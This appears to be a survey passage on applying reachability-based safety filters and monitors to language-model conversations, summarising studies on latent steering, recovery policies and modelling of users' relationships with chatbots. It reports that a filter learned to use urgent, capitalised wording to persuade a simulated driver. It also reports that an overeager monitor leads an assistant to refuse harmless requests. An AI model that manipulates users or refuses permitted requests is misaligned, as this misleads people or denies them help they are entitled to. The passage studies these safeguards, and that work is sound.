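The drivers may also have adapted to the filter. When the assistance ended, lap times in both filtered groups got worse, and they became slightly slower than the unassisted group. The differences were not significant, but Oh and colleagues suspect that drivers had come to rely on the filters. If so, a model of how people drive without a filter may be wrong once they have one.

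During training, the opponent was part of the environment and did not try to cause collisions. An opponent that tried to cause one could always swerve into the car beside it, so a filter that guarded against this would make overtaking impossible. The new filter therefore gives no absolute guarantee against collisions. The reduction in collisions was not statistically significant.

### Recoverability in conversation

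Bajcsy and Fisac propose applying the recoverability definition to conversations with language models. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl harms nobody, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. The chatbot can prevent this by specifying a microwave-safe bowl.

The state is the model's internal representation of the conversation, and the action is the model's next words. The disturbance is whatever the person says or does. Failure is the violation of a critical need, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. A conversation is recoverable if the model has some way of replying that avoids failure for every human response the designers consider allowable. Some needs could come from rules set by society or from common sense. Others, such as avoiding a food the user is severely allergic to, are personal, so the user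 has to state them or the system has to infer them.

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability to the text of a single reply. Each step produces one *token*, a word or part of a word. The state is the output of one of the model's internal layers for the latest token, and failure is text that a separate classifier labels offensive. A small network predicts the lowest margin to failure over the rest of the reply. If the predicted margin is too low, the filter tries small random changes to the state and applies the one with the highest predicted margin.

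On Llama2-7b, the monitor detected 98 per cent of offensive replies and correctly accepted 75 per cent of the others. Across five models, it warned 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average. For prompts that would otherwise have led to offensive replies, steering made between 54 and 85 per cent of the replies inoffensive, depending on the model. The classifier that defined failure also scored the results. Steering also made some replies less coherent.

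The network predicts what the model will write if nobody intervenes, so a negative value means that the model is heading for offensive text, which an intervention might still prevent. States with negative values therefore form the backward set of one fixed policy, not the complement of the viability kernel. The person does nothing after writing the prompt, so the experiment does not test the feedback between user and model that Bajcsy and Fisac want to analyse.

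*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies the fixed-set definition in a similar setting. A learned classifier marks a safe region among the model's internal states, and a barrier inequality determines the corrections that keep them there. *GenCtrl* (2026) instead treats the user's inputs as the control and examines which outputs a user can make the model produce.

### Recovery instead of refusal

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a filter on the consequences of a language model's outputs instead of on their wording. They first tested it on a simulated car, which a language model steered using written descriptions of the car's surroundings. When the filter's recovery policy did all the steering, the car reached its goal safely in 77 per cent of runs, compared with 85 per cent for a policy that received the true state.

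They also compared the complete filter with a monitor that stopped the simulation only if the next action would cause an immediate collision. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping the simulation prevented the crash, which would not work for a real car. Giving it a good recovery policy hardly helped, because it often detected danger too late to recover. The car reached the goal more often with the complete filter, because the filter's monitor and recovery policy had learned together. The filter still overestimated its ability to recover, recognising only 56 per cent of the actions from which its recovery policy would fail.

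In a shopping test, the filter had to keep a basket under $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. It succeeded from seven of eight starting baskets. GPT-4o, a much larger model without special training, also succeeded from seven.

In the test closest to conversation, the filter gave written advice to a simulated driver, which was itself a language model. The advice raised the share of successful runs from 45 to 64 per cent. For a driver that listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the share rose from 26 to 42 per cent, and the filter learned to stress the danger and use capital letters. The researchers gave the filter the correct steering action, so it only had to persuade the driver to take it. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that people could manipulate users by misusing systems that plan around human reactions.

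### Modelling the user over many turns

*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) models how a user's relationship with a chatbot develops. The state is one of five stages, from using the chatbot as a tool to replacing human relationships with it. The system cannot observe the stage directly and estimates it from the user's messages. The action is a type of reply, such as encouraging companionship or maintaining boundaries, and failure is reaching a stage that the designers consider harmful.

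The filter permits a type of reply if it can start a plan that satisfies

min over user models of P(no harmful stage within L turns) ≥ 1 − δ.

The plan ends with protective replies, which serve as the backup policy. The condition is robust and probabilistic because it limits the chance of harm under every candidate model of the user. Suppose a plan has a 2 per cent chance of harm under one model and 7 per cent under another. With δ = 0.05, the filter rejects the plan because 7 per cent exceeds the limit, even though the average is 4.5 per cent.

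In simulations where protective replies had little effect, planning ahead reduced harm and was about as useful as a filter with memory of earlier turns. Picano and Niyato also tested how well a model could detect the relevant cues in real messages. But they simulated users' reactions to the replies, so the results do not show that the candidate models describe real people.

| Source | State | Action | Failure |
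|---|---|---|---|
| Bajcsy and Fisac | Model's representation of the conversation | Next words | Violation of a critical need |
| Karnik and Bansal | Internal layer's output for the latest token | Small change to that output | Offensive text |
| Pandya and colleagues | Written description of the situation | Command or advice | Collision or overspending |
| Picano and Niyato | Stage of the relationship | Type of reply | Harmful stage |

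### Where the analogy is weakest

The bound on the disturbance is the hardest part to carry over from cars to conversation. Brakes and tyres limit what another driver can do, but a user could follow almost any reply with a harmful act. If the analysis allows every possible act, few or no conversations are recoverable. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest excluding cases where a person knowingly does something harmful. That choice involves a judgement about responsibility that measuring the user cannot settle.

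Failure is also hard to observe. A car's sensors can detect a collision, but a chatbot may never receive evidence that its advice caused an injury. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore define failure in practice by what the system can infer. When they gave GPT-4 a conversation about making popcorn in a microwave, it could infer only that the user might have been harmed, because the transcript did not include what the bowl was made of.

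The user's intentions are also hidden. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) trains a monitor that gives an assistant feedback at every turn. The monitor has to infer the user's intent from the conversation alone, and if it intervenes too readily, the assistant refuses harmless requests.

Refusing to reply is not always a safe backup. A car can avoid hitting a wall by stopping, but a chatbot that stops replying to someone in distress may leave that person worse off. Picano and Niyato assume that a protective type of reply is always available, but how well it protects someone depends on who reads it.
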